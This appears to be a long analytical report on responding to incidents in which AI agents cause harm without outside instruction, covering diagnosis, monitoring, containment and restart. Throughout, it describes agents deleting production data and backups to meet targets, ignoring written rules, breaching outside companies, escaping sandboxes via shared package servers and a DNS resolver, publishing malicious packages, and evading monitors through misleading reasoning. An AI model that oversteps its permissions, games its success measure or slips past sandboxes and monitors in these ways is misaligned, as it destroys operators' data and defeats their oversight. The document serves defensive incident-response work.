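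The deletion caused a severe loss, and nobody at PocketOS wanted it. One could therefore say that the agent broke an implicit policy, but one could also say that the company's actual policy was to allow the deletion.

In the Tech Trenches blog post *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a programmer describes the reverse situation. He had told his coding agent never to send code to the shared repository without explicit instruction. The rule was in capitals in a file the agent read at the start of every session, but the agent sent code anyway. This broke an explicit policy but was probably too minor to count as significant. He blames himself, because he gave the agent access to the repository and relied on a written rule to stop it from using that access.

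*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that permission to use a tool doesn't authorise every use of it. For example, a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. By that reasoning, PocketOS's blanket permission doesn't settle whether the action was authorised, and one should ask what the task was for. A practical test would be whether the operator would have refused if the agent had asked first.

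After a disaster, every operator will say that it would have refused to allow the action. Anthropic at first argued that its models had done as they were told. Attacking real companies surely broke an implicit policy, but nobody stated that policy until a loss of this kind occurred. Operators can reduce the uncertainty by writing limits down in advance, and the agencies ask them to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action. But if the written limits don't cover an action, people with an interest in the answer will classify it afterwards.

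### Establishing the cause during an incident

Even a clear definition would be hard to apply during an incident. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not know its models had got into Hugging Face until roughly a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the intrusion. During that week, Hugging Face's staff had no particular reason to suspect an AI system that no human had sent, and they were right to treat the intrusion as an attack.

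The explanation of an incident can keep changing long after the danger is over. Anthropic revised its July diagnosis at the end of August. AISI ran its tests in late July and published its analysis of the model's part in the incident on 23 October.

A more basic difficulty is that "uninstructed" describes an absence. A responder can prove an attack by finding the planted instruction. To prove that nobody instructed the agent, the responder has to search everywhere an instruction could be and find nothing, and would still miss a well-hidden backdoor. In practice, "uninstructed" will often mean that nobody has found an instruction yet.

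The agent's own account doesn't settle the question either. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, says existing incident-response frameworks don't adequately address "unobservable decision rationales". It warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they can't work out how far an incident extends.

The company could get better evidence by replaying the run many times from the same point, with and without a suspicious file, to see whether the deletions stop when the file is missing. But agents don't behave the same way every time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a May 2026 NIST workshop, lists this among the obstacles to investigating AI incidents. Suppose the executor would delete the backups in one run out of 20 even without the file. Twenty replays without it would then show no deletions 36% of the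 time (0.95²⁰), and the company might wrongly blame the file. It would need about 60 replays without the file to bring that chance below 5%.

Replays also need technical records that the company may not hold. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, cloud companies and other vendors may control them, and that workshop participants wanted contracts requiring vendors to provide evidence. Without such a contract, a company could find a deletion in its log and be unable to explain it.

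### Outside victims and ordinary deployers

The definition suits a laboratory investigating its own agents much better than it suits anyone else. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying the guidance is aimed at organisations working with highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, but they did not write the guidance for companies like the one with the three storage agents.

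A Mitiga executive's column in TechRadar argues that a control incident is an intrusion from the victim's side, and that the victim should report it as one. The column points out that none of the organisations the agents reached was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit, and that there are only a handful of laboratories, while tens of thousands of businesses use what they build.

That is good advice, and it shows that the new category is of little use to an outsider. Hugging Face could not have classed the action as "uninstructed", because the instructions were in OpenAI's records. The practices treat outside victims mainly as people to inform, telling laboratories to notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised, including parties that were not the final target.

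The column also calls the definition's exclusion of prompt injection and backdoors a blind spot. This criticism is weaker, because security teams already have procedures for attacks, and a category that included every attack on an agent would lose most of its purpose. The main risk is that an event of unknown cause is handled under neither the procedures for attacks nor those for uninstructed actions. NIST has said that later phases of its work may cover more on agents, so some of these gaps may be temporary.

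### Different causes need different repairs

If responders often can't establish the cause in time, and the first measures are much the same anyway, one might conclude that the distinction isn't worth the effort. The reply, which Eurasia Review puts briefly, is that "different causes may require different investigations" even when the visible result is similar. The backups show why:

- After a prompt injection, the company has to remove the planted file, find out how the outsider put it there, and check which other agents have read it.
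- If the model has a backdoor, it has to stop using the model. New instructions won't help, and other customers may be running the same one.
- After an uninstructed deletion, it has to change the task, the verifier's test and the executor's permissions, and tell the developer, which may need to change the model's training.

A wrong diagnosis can leave the cause of the harm in place. If the company mistakes an uninstructed deletion for an injection, it will install a filter for planted instructions, restart the executor with the same savings target, and quite possibly lose the next set of backups. If it mistakes an injection for an uninstructed deletion, it will rewrite the task and leave the intruder's file in its storage.

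AISI acted on this reasoning when it investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, separately from its work on the security and monitoring of its test environments (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI 2026). It says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, but it still considered the behaviour worth investigating because companies increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks in places that no tester has secured. The same reasoning underlies the agencies' advice that recovery from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it, a concern that hardly arises when an intruder caused the incident.

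The classification also affects who hears about an incident. Existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, continue to apply. But the agencies ask for information specific to control incidents and near-misses only on a voluntary basis. An agent that made unauthorised payments without compromising any computer might therefore fall under no cybersecurity reporting duty at all. (The definitions may still turn up in contracts and court cases, as the National Law Review expects.)

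### Two handbooks or one

NIST now has to decide whether to build the distinction into its general guidance. NIST (2025) finalised the current revision of its incident response handbook, SP 800-61, in April 2025. Nelson (2026) told the May workshop, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, that the handbook is for cybersecurity incidents. He listed three roles that AI could play in an incident: a target, a deceiver (for instance, one that writes better phishing messages) and a force-multiplier for an attacker or defender. The list does not include an agent that does harm on nobody's behalf. Nelson also asked which incidents would justify new guidance, and OpenAI's agents caused one two months later.

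*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), from the same workshop, proposes a broader scheme. AI is the *object* of an incident when an adversary has compromised its security, for example through prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. It is the *subject* when its use or failure causes the harm, a category that includes reward hacking, hallucinations and operational failures in high-stakes settings.

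NIST published its report on the workshop, NIST IR 8621, in November 2026. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering dividing the guidance in SP 800-61 along similar lines. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines and says the details will change with feedback.

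This division would not separate attacks from accidents. Raunak and Cihon's second category includes state hackers who use a model to run their operations and criminals who use one to help make a biological weapon. Part B could therefore include both a deliberate attack carried out with AI and an executor that deletes backups to save money. The October definition would separate the two, because the hackers' agent is following instructions. An older scheme, from a 2021 white paper, would also separate them. According to In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, the paper classed unauthorised decisions and user error as unintentional, and backdoors and poisoned data as intentional.

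The case against separate guidance is that responders would have to choose which part to follow before knowing the cause. Security staff could spend the first day looking for an intruder while the people who understand the model assume the incident isn't theirs to handle. Mixed cases, such as the agent that a malicious user sent for malware, need both kinds of expertise at once. OWASP already lists misaligned behaviour and attacks in one taxonomy, but its treatment of the Replit deletion shows that a shared taxonomy doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

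However, guides that cover both attacks and unintended harm tend to give unintended harm little room, as NIST's 2012 guide on risk assessment did. A Part B would at least require someone to write instructions for cases where there is no intruder to find.

A reasonable compromise would be a common procedure for the first hours, when the job is to stop the agent and keep the evidence, and separate ones for the investigation and repair. The incident record would then need to allow for uncertainty about the cause. Eurasia Review suggests that it distinguish what investigators observed from their hypotheses about what the agent intended. For the backups, the company would first record that the executor deleted them with valid credentials and that the cause is unknown. It could add a cause later, and change it if a replay or the developer's records contradicted it.

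## Can harmful behaviour be detected when every action is authorised?

The company could still have replaced its backups if a monitor had alerted it before the live data failed.

Much security software looks for signatures, which are patterns known from earlier attacks, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server that criminals use. Automated defences do catch some of what agents do. PyPI, the public registry on which Mythos 5 published its malicious package, removed the package automatically, according to Anthropic. But the executor's actions match no signature, because it logs in with its own credentials and uses the storage service's ordinary delete command, as it does on any other day.

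Human intruders benefit from the same gap. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) describes "living off the land", in which adversaries use legitimate tools already in a network. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports on CISA's simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure organisations. At the first, CISA's team broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved on to other systems, and the security staff never flagged any of it. The second organisation caught and isolated the initial attempt. Detection without signatures is therefore possible, but an intruder has to break in first, while the executor already has access.

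### What each record shows

The US agencies' practices of October 2026 ask operators to monitor four layers, which the National Law Review lists as the model, the harness, the host (the machine the agent runs on) and the network. The Mitiga executive's column in TechRadar wants two more kinds of record: identity records, which show the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses, and the logs of whatever system the agent acts on. For the deleted backups, these records would contain roughly the following:

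| Record | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model: reasoning and outputs | The executor writes that the backups are large and nobody reads them | Any reasons the executor did not write down |
| Harness: tool calls and their results | A delete command for each backup folder | Whether other copies exist |
| Host: programs and files on the executor's machine | The usual program running as usual | The deletion, which happens at the cloud provider |
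| Network: connections | Normal encrypted traffic to the storage service | Which files the commands concerned |
| Identity: accounts and permissions | The executor used its own valid credentials | Whether the deletion served the company's purpose |
| The storage system's own log | The name, size and time of every deletion | What the company had asked for |

A reader would see little wrong in any one of these records, but could detect the harm by combining them, for instance by comparing the storage log with the original task. The storage system could also count the restorable copies of each file and raise an alarm when none remain, which would require no judgement about the agent.

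People disagree about which records matter most. The TechRadar column calls identity records independent evidence, because the agent doesn't write them, and says companies should treat an agent's report about itself as a claim. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may not capture unauthorised agent actions, and they wanted records of an AI system's reasoning. The two positions are compatible, since account logs are better evidence of what an agent did and reasoning is better evidence of why. For a company that rents its agents, its own account logs are usually the only records it can get quickly.

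These records are useful only if the agent can't alter them. The agencies ask operators to keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This matters particularly for the storage agents, because logs take up a lot of space and people rarely read them, so an executor with a savings target has an obvious reason to delete them after the backups.

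### Decoys and baselines

A canary is a decoy, such as a fake file or password, that no legitimate task requires. Anyone who touches it has probably gone somewhere they shouldn't. The agencies recommend canaries for detecting agents that have gained access outside their intended limits. Tracebit, which sells canaries, says they produce few alerts and that each alert is a strong sign of risk. It says this depends on the company using them first identifying harmless visitors, such as its own security scanners.

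Canaries would have worked well in some of the cases already described. Irregular's backup agent found an administrator's password in a nearby file and used it to switch off the antivirus program. If the password had been a decoy, the first login with it would have triggered an alarm.

Decoys suit the executor less well, because it never left its permitted area. Decoy files are also meant to go unused. An agent that has to remove unused files would be doing its job if it deleted one, so the company would get an alarm whether the clean-up was going well or badly. Decoy credentials avoid this problem, since saving storage never requires logging in as someone else.

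Another method is to record what each agent normally does and raise an alert when it departs from that baseline. The TechRadar column recommends building the baseline in the systems the agent acts on. If the executor usually deletes 200 files a day and then deletes 40,000 in an hour, someone should investigate.

But a new agent has no history, and its first big clean-up will look abnormal even if every deleted file is rubbish. Baselines also go out of date. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that both agents and their surroundings change. If the executor deletes one old backup a week, the baseline will come to include deleting backups, and the alert may never go off.

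### Models that judge a whole run

Because a harmful run can consist of acceptable steps, some developers use a model to read an agent's whole trajectory. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes one way to do this. Cisco wrote detailed definitions of three failures that arise without any identifiable outside instruction, for a model to apply to each case:

- *Excessive agency:* the agent goes beyond the authority it was given, for example by skipping an approval or using a tool outside the task.
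- *Goal drift:* the agent adds unauthorised work, replaces its goal with another, or gradually drops its own limits during a long session.
- *Reward hacking:* the agent games the measure of success.

The definitions distinguish a brief deviation that the agent corrects from one that continues towards harm. A user stepping in doesn't count as the agent correcting itself. Verified restoration of the files can clear the executor of causing lasting harm, but any breach of authority stays in the audit record.

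Deleting the backups fits reward hacking best, as it fitted metric overfitting in the threat catalogues. It fits goal drift poorly because the executor pursued the 20% saving throughout, so a judge that looked only for a change of goal could pass the whole run. To catch the deletion, the company would have to tell the judge what the saving was for. If it had told the executor too, the backups might have survived without a judge. Cisco's announcement gives no figures for how accurately a model applies the definitions.

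Anthropic tested several other monitors on the records of its first three incidents and published the figures. One, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, checks an agent's proposed actions and can block them before they run. Another, an offline monitor, reviews records afterwards. Anthropic also tested the cyber classifiers that normally stop customers from using its models to hack.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
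|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: share of actions it would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have caught the incident |
| Cyber classifiers: share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The shares in the table differ from the chances of stopping an incident, because a single flagged turn is enough for the cyber classifiers to end a session. Anthropic therefore concludes that the classifiers would have blocked all three attacks, and it thinks auto mode would have stopped two. Monitors can miss harm when an agent's own account misleads them or when a harmful run resembles permitted work. When Anthropic hid Mythos 5's written reasoning from the offline monitor, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. For the internal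 model, however, the reasoning revealed the incident, so an operator has reason to run the check both with and without it.

Three incidents are a small test, and Anthropic already knew that all three were harmful. It says the blocking monitor it built after the incidents catches this behaviour reliably, but a monitor designed around known cases should do well on them. The cyber classifiers also wouldn't catch the deletion of the backups, because deleting files to save money doesn't look like hacking.

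The earlier evidence in Rao and colleagues' report is less direct. They cite research in which monitoring a model's reasoning showed early promise, and an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success in the exercise depended heavily on having samples of the training data. The team without them failed, and most operators don't have them either.

### 1,410 false alarms for five real ones

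An operator needs to know a monitor's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. Anthropic doesn't use auto mode or its cyber classifiers in hacking tests because they flag too much. False alarms are a bigger problem when the harmful behaviour is rare.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six harmful ones, in three incidents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch about five of the six harmful runs on average and raise about 1,410 false alarms. If each false alarm took 20 minutes to check, staff would spend about 470 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks for one person, to find those five runs.

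In general, if a proportion p of runs is harmful, the monitor catches a proportion d of those, and it wrongly flags a proportion f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Here p, the share of runs that are harmful, is about 0.004%, so only about 0.4% of alarms are real. Improving the detection rate barely helps, because a monitor that caught all six harmful runs would still raise 1,410 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 26,000.

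An operator can do better by requiring two signals to agree, or by examining only the runs in which an agent did something with serious consequences:

| Arrangement | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on every run | 5.4 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| Two such monitors with independent errors; both must flag a run | 4.9 | 14 | 26% |
| The same, but the second monitor agrees with one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 4.9 | 141 | 3% |
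| One monitor, only on the 1% of runs that contain a high-impact action | 5.4 | 14 | 28% |

As with multiple verifiers, much depends on whether the detectors' errors are independent. Two models that read the same record may well flag the same harmless runs. A model's verdict and an alarm from the storage system are more likely to be wrong for different reasons.

The last row assumes that all six harmful runs contain an action on the high-impact list, such as publishing software or using credentials from outside the test. That is generous, because whoever writes the list may leave out actions that turn out to be harmful. Few people would have listed filling in a web form, but in July 2026 an Anthropic model used a public one to send a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was trying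 example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions but not forms in general.

The list for the backups is much easier to write. The company might permanently delete backups only twice a month, so a person can check both deletions without a monitor.

Anthropic's later, wider search also worked in two stages. It first scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and found them in 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those.

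BTW Media points out that six in 141,006 is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because the runs differed in model, configuration, date and opportunity. The count is also incomplete, since the first search missed the fourth incident.

### Time to notice and time to notify

Reports of delay often combine two periods: how long the developer took to notice what its agent had done, and how long it then took to tell the people affected. For several of the 2026 cases, the published dates allow us to separate them:

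| Case | Time to notice | Time to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents, the earliest in April | Three to four months for the earliest; found on 24 July | Three days; Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organisations by 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | About seven months; found in August | Anthropic has told everyone affected but gives no date |
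| False tip to the Philadelphia police, 18 July | 72 days; found on 28 September | Nine days; police told on 7 October |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Roughly a week, by CNAS's estimate | Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself |

Two more cases have only one figure each. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, and according to TechRadar's column, Google took roughly four months to confirm Gemini's breaches. Neither figure shows how much of the delay was due to the company not knowing.

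In the cases with both dates, incidents took far longer to notice than to report. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Only nine of the 81 days passed after Anthropic knew. That was slower than the three days in July, but faster notification alone would have saved the police little time.

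The victims were not well placed to notice either. The two organisations Anthropic reached in July had not detected the activity. Philadelphia's website had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it, but the police didn't know an AI model had sent it.

Evidence of all three July incidents had been in Anthropic's records since the runs took place, but Anthropic didn't find it until it began a review on 23 July. It had found all three incidents by the next day. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of including none of the six harmful ones. In August Anthropic added a classifier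 that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Victims who are notified late can also lose evidence, because logs are eventually deleted. According to the TechRadar column, companies typically keep them for 90 days. With that retention period, Australia would have had six days left to save the first entries, and the companies that Gemini broke into would have had no logs from the time of the breach.

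### Privacy, storage and staff

A company could keep its logs longer, but more complete records create their own risks. The executor's trajectory may include the names and contents of customers' files, so a monitoring system that stores every step creates a second copy of the data the company is trying to protect. Rao and colleagues report that privacy law and promises to customers can prevent companies from sharing such logs, even with investigators who need them. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal who was using it.

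Under the October practices, operators should keep tamper-resistant logs that let them reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning. After an incident, they should also preserve the model's weights, the test environments and any actions the system rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. The National Law Review advises companies to work out before an incident how to reconcile this with their deletion schedules and their duties to minimise personal data. A small operator can't preserve the weights of a model it rents, and may struggle to pay for keeping the other evidence.

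Staff are probably the scarcest resource. Rao and colleagues list the cost of hiring and training experts and the difficulty of sustaining human review as a system grows among the barriers to monitoring. Reviewers can also become too used to false alarms. When Anthropic's automated tools flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The number of flags had been growing faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic also had its own models to do most of the reading when it searched 481 million records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats a search of that size as highly unusual.

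### The gaps that NIST found

Rao and colleagues' report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It records what these people considered difficult and doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. Several of the gaps affect the company with the storage agents directly:

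- There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and it is often unclear what to measure.
- Developers, hosts and operators each have only part of the information, and they have no settled way to share it.
- Identifiers for agents are not yet standardised, which makes unexpected activity harder to trace.
- People don't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

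The report also sorts monitoring into six categories, but the deleted backups don't fit neatly into either of the two most relevant ones. Security monitoring covers "adversarial attacks and misuse", so it leaves out an executor that nobody attacked or misused. Functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended, is a closer fit. But the people who do it usually watch for errors and falling performance, and the executor was doing well by those measures.

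MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may update its log management guidance, SP 800-92, to cover AI systems, and may develop common practices for tracing what those systems do. Better records won't help a company that has no plan for using them. One workshop participant said it was unclear what anyone should do after a monitor finds an anomaly.

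## Can the behaviour be contained once it starts?

An alarm about an agent is useful only if a person or program can then stop the agent. A team first limits what the agent can reach, then cuts it off if it goes too far, pauses it and others like it, cancels its credentials, removes whatever it left behind, and restarts from a state that somebody has checked. The first two steps have to be ready before the agent starts. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA therefore ask operators to write down how they will respond to particular scenarios and to build the means of enforcing those responses automatically.

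### Isolation and the routes it left open

A single-use environment is a virtual computer that the operator creates for one run and then discards, so the next agent finds nothing left by the last one. A network allowlist restricts an agent to a few approved destinations. The agencies recommend both, and want any permitted traffic to pass through a monitored gateway. They also tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

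In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages on a package server that their sandboxes shared, so discarding each sandbox would not have removed them. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) recounts, from OpenAI's report, how an OpenAI model found another way to get messages out of its sandbox on 20 September. The model had to identify who wrote a blog post from biographical clues, inside a sandbox meant to keep it off the live internet. When its search tool returned irrelevant material, it tried the big search engines directly, but the sandbox blocked those connections. It could still reach the resolver, the service that turns domain names into network addresses, and used it to send a public chatbot a question about the capital of France. After getting an answer, it sent 18 more questions. Most passed on clues about the writer, but in four it looked for a way to browse the web or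 escape the sandbox by a different route.

In both incidents, the blocks worked on the routes they covered, but the agents got out through a service that programs routinely need. An allowlist therefore has to account for what a permitted service will pass on to others. Agents can also communicate with each other outside the sandbox. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* mentions OpenAI agents that did this through an old wiki website despite restrictions.

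The same essay argues that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. It calls for organisational changes as well as research, so that companies adopt the methods they already have. The September run supports this recommendation, because OpenAI had had two months since the attack to look for open routes and one remained.

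For the backups, isolation can contain only some of the harm. The company could allow the executor to contact only the storage service, which would protect outsiders but wouldn't prevent the damage the executor does within that service.

### Rate limits and automatic cut-offs

Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) describes a similar concern about attacks, after CISA reported intrusions across government and critical infrastructure.

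Suppose the executor deletes 40,000 files an hour. If an employee takes 20 minutes to respond to the alarm, the executor will have deleted about 13,300 files by then. An automatic cut-off at 1,000 files would stop it after 90 seconds. Anthropic's newer classifier works on the same principle.

A rate limit slows the agent down instead of stopping it. At 500 files an hour, the company would lose only about 170 files in the same 20 minutes, but a legitimate clean-up of 40,000 useless files would take 80 hours. The limit also helps only if somebody uses the extra time to step in. If nobody looks until the monthly bill arrives, the company could still lose 360,000 files.

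The choice of unit also matters, because one command can remove a folder that holds years of backups, and a counter might record it as a single deletion. It would be safer to count the volume of data deleted, or to suspend the executor before any file loses its last restorable copy.

### Stopping the agent and withdrawing its access

According to the National Law Review, the agencies want operators to shut down affected runs automatically during an incident, pause similar agents, and investigate whether those agents took part or show the same failure of control. In the backup example, the company would pause the executor at the second site, which has the same model and savings target. It would also have to pause the planner, which may start another executor if a step is unfinished.

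Telling an agent to stop is not enough, as Summer Yue found when hers kept deleting her emails. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation checks that an agent is doing nothing after a stop order and can no longer access any system. The drill has to cover agents working as a team. An organisation could run one with dummy files by starting a clean-up, giving the stop order halfway through, and counting every deletion that follows, whichever agent or service carried it out. It would then test whether the credentials used for the deletions still worked.

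Disconnecting the executor's machine might not pass this drill. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants thought isolating a single host might not be enough, since an agent can act through many tools and connected services. If the executor has already submitted a bulk deletion, the cloud provider will complete it even if the executor's machine is offline.

Participants therefore wanted more attention to containment by authorisation, which means revoking an agent's permissions wherever it uses them. The company would withdraw the executor's right to delete in every service at once, so its delete commands would fail from any machine. The company would have to separately cancel any queued jobs that the provider had already approved.

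Containment is much easier if each agent has its own identity. If the executor shares a login with the program that receives customers' uploads, the company can't cut off the executor without breaking the uploads. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) draws on his experience as head of the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents. He says the service accounts, keys and tokens that AI systems create never appear in the inventories responders use, so responders can't tell what a compromised account can reach or which part of the business will fail if they cancel it. He recommends listing every such identity with its permissions, its purpose, a human owner and a tested plan for revoking it.

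Some credentials are beyond the operator's control. As the column in TechRadar points out, the agencies ask laboratories to revoke only those "under the organization's control", so anyone whose systems an agent has entered must revoke their own. OpenAI could shut down its agents in July, but the credentials they had found belonged to Hugging Face. In such cases, containment may depend on how soon the victim learns what happened.

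### What an agent leaves behind

In security, "persistence" means anything that keeps an intruder's access or activity going after the security team has shut the intruder out. The agencies ask operators to remove code backdoors and hidden communication channels. They also ask operators to pay particular attention beforehand to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. The TechRadar column adds newly authorised apps, published software packages, changes to code repositories and notes for other agents.

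An agent's changes can keep taking effect after it is stopped, even if the agent wasn't trying to persist. Suppose the executor tries to keep costs down by creating a storage rule that deletes any backup after seven days. The cloud provider applies the rule every night, so backups would continue to disappear even if the company stopped all three agents and cancelled all their credentials. The company wouldn't find the rule by searching for running programs, but it could find it by comparing the storage settings with a copy saved before the run.

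The agencies recommend rebuilding compromised environments, which removes leftovers nobody has found. But rebuilding can destroy evidence, as can automatically discarding a single-use environment, so the company has to copy the records elsewhere before it rebuilds. The agencies also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. A model that shares the executor's blind spots might miss the flaws in the executor's reasons for deleting the backups.

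### Copies the agent cannot reach

Containing an agent does not restore the files it has already deleted. IT Brew reports that the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups. Shutting the agent down afterwards could not have restored either. The company in the running example needs a set of backups in an account whose credentials the executor does not have and cannot obtain.

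That second set must not be a mirror, because a mirror repeats every change and would soon repeat the deletion. It also has to keep backups for longer than the company takes to notice a problem, which was about seven months in Anthropic's January incident. If the separate account keeps old backups for 30 days and the company discovers the problem after 90, anything the executor deleted at the start will have expired there too. A trial restore every month would be cheaper than keeping everything for seven months, since the company would then notice within about a month and could manage with 60 days.

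If the live data is still intact, a new backup protects the company against a later failure. But it does not recover older versions, which the company would need if, for example, somebody had corrupted a file months earlier.

| Step | What the company does | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps a second set of backups in an account the executor cannot reach | Makes the loss recoverable |
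| Automatic cut-off | Suspends deletions after 1,000 files, or before any file loses its last copy | Limits the loss or prevents it |
| Pausing | Stops the executor, the planner and the executor at the second site | Saves the second site's copies; too late for files already deleted |
| Revocation | Withdraws the executor's right to delete in every service | Prevents further commands; too late for files already deleted |
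| Removing leftovers | Cancels queued jobs and the nightly deletion rule | Saves the backups that these had not yet reached |
| Restoration | Copies the backups back from the separate account | Repairs the loss, if those copies exist and work |
| Restart | Tests the new limits before the next clean-up | Protects only future backups |

### Restarting without repeating the incident

Before agents resume work, the agencies want the operator to rebuild the system from verified versions of the model weights, harness code and tool settings, and to fix or report any vulnerability the agent exploited. The operator should then check that the monitors, logs, allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work.

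The company should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the executor's recorded commands under the new storage rules, using dummy files. If the storage system doesn't refuse the first command that would delete a last copy, the fix doesn't address what went wrong.

But a replay tests only one route. In OpenAI's September run, the model went from its search tool to the search engines and then to the resolver within one task, so closing the last route reveals little about what it would have tried next. The company should also let the executor attempt the task from the start many times, with the new rules in place and no real data at risk.

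The agencies also require "training-safe recovery" from incidents that occur while a developer is training a model. The recovery must neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect in future. Reinforcement learning can do both, because it makes the steps that led to a reward more likely. Suppose agents break out of their sandboxes in 100 training runs and complete their tasks. If all 100 runs earn the reward, the training encourages breaking out. If a monitor catches 80 of the runs and the developer penalises those, the other 20 still earn the reward, so the training may favour whatever kept the monitor from noticing them.

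Leaving the 80 runs out of training avoids that penalty but still rewards the 20. The developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint, but this helps only if it predates the behaviour. OpenAI traced similar behaviour to training runs two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so a checkpoint from the previous week would probably have had the same tendency. An operator that rents a model has a smaller version of this problem. If the executor keeps notes between runs, and one says that deleting backups met the target, the company should remove that note before restarting.

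The agencies ask operators to resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk, and to document the decision. They also recommend independent auditors and evaluators, The Vanguard USA reports. But the practices are voluntary, so the laboratory still makes the final decision. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September run. Zinner asks whether a laboratory that has lost control of its agents should decide alone when it is safe to try again.

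### Japan's proposal for smaller shutdowns

Stopping everything is the simplest response when nobody knows what is wrong. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) tries to make it less often necessary. AI-IRS, short for AI Incident Response System, is a conceptual framework that adds to existing incident procedures and does not replace them. It assesses a system by observability, meaning how far people can see what the AI is doing and why, and controllability, meaning how far they can limit its effects. The backup example could fall into any of the four combinations:

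| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | The company sees which deletions are harmful and blocks only those | The company watches the backups disappear and has no means of stopping it |
| Not observable | The company knows that files are vanishing but not why, so it shuts down every agent | The company finds out when a restore fails |

The Institute wants operators to contain a problem within the smallest possible unit. They might disconnect one outside service, stop one module, block an agent from writing to its memory or switch to another model, while everything else continues to run. To do this, operators need a record of the system's components and their dependencies, and a register of containment measures prepared in advance. The Institute also recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges that still works when the rest of the system behaves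 abnormally.

In the most ambitious form of AI-IRS, another AI, called the "Incident Judge", works out where the problem started and selects the smallest sufficient action. The Institute imagines an agent that plans a company's production and shipping and mistakes an instruction hidden in a report for a shipping order. AI-IRS blocks the shipment and lets other work continue. Without it, staff notice the warehouse running at night only after the goods have left. This example is an attack, but an agent could also order an unwanted shipment without being attacked, and AI-IRS would block that in the same way.

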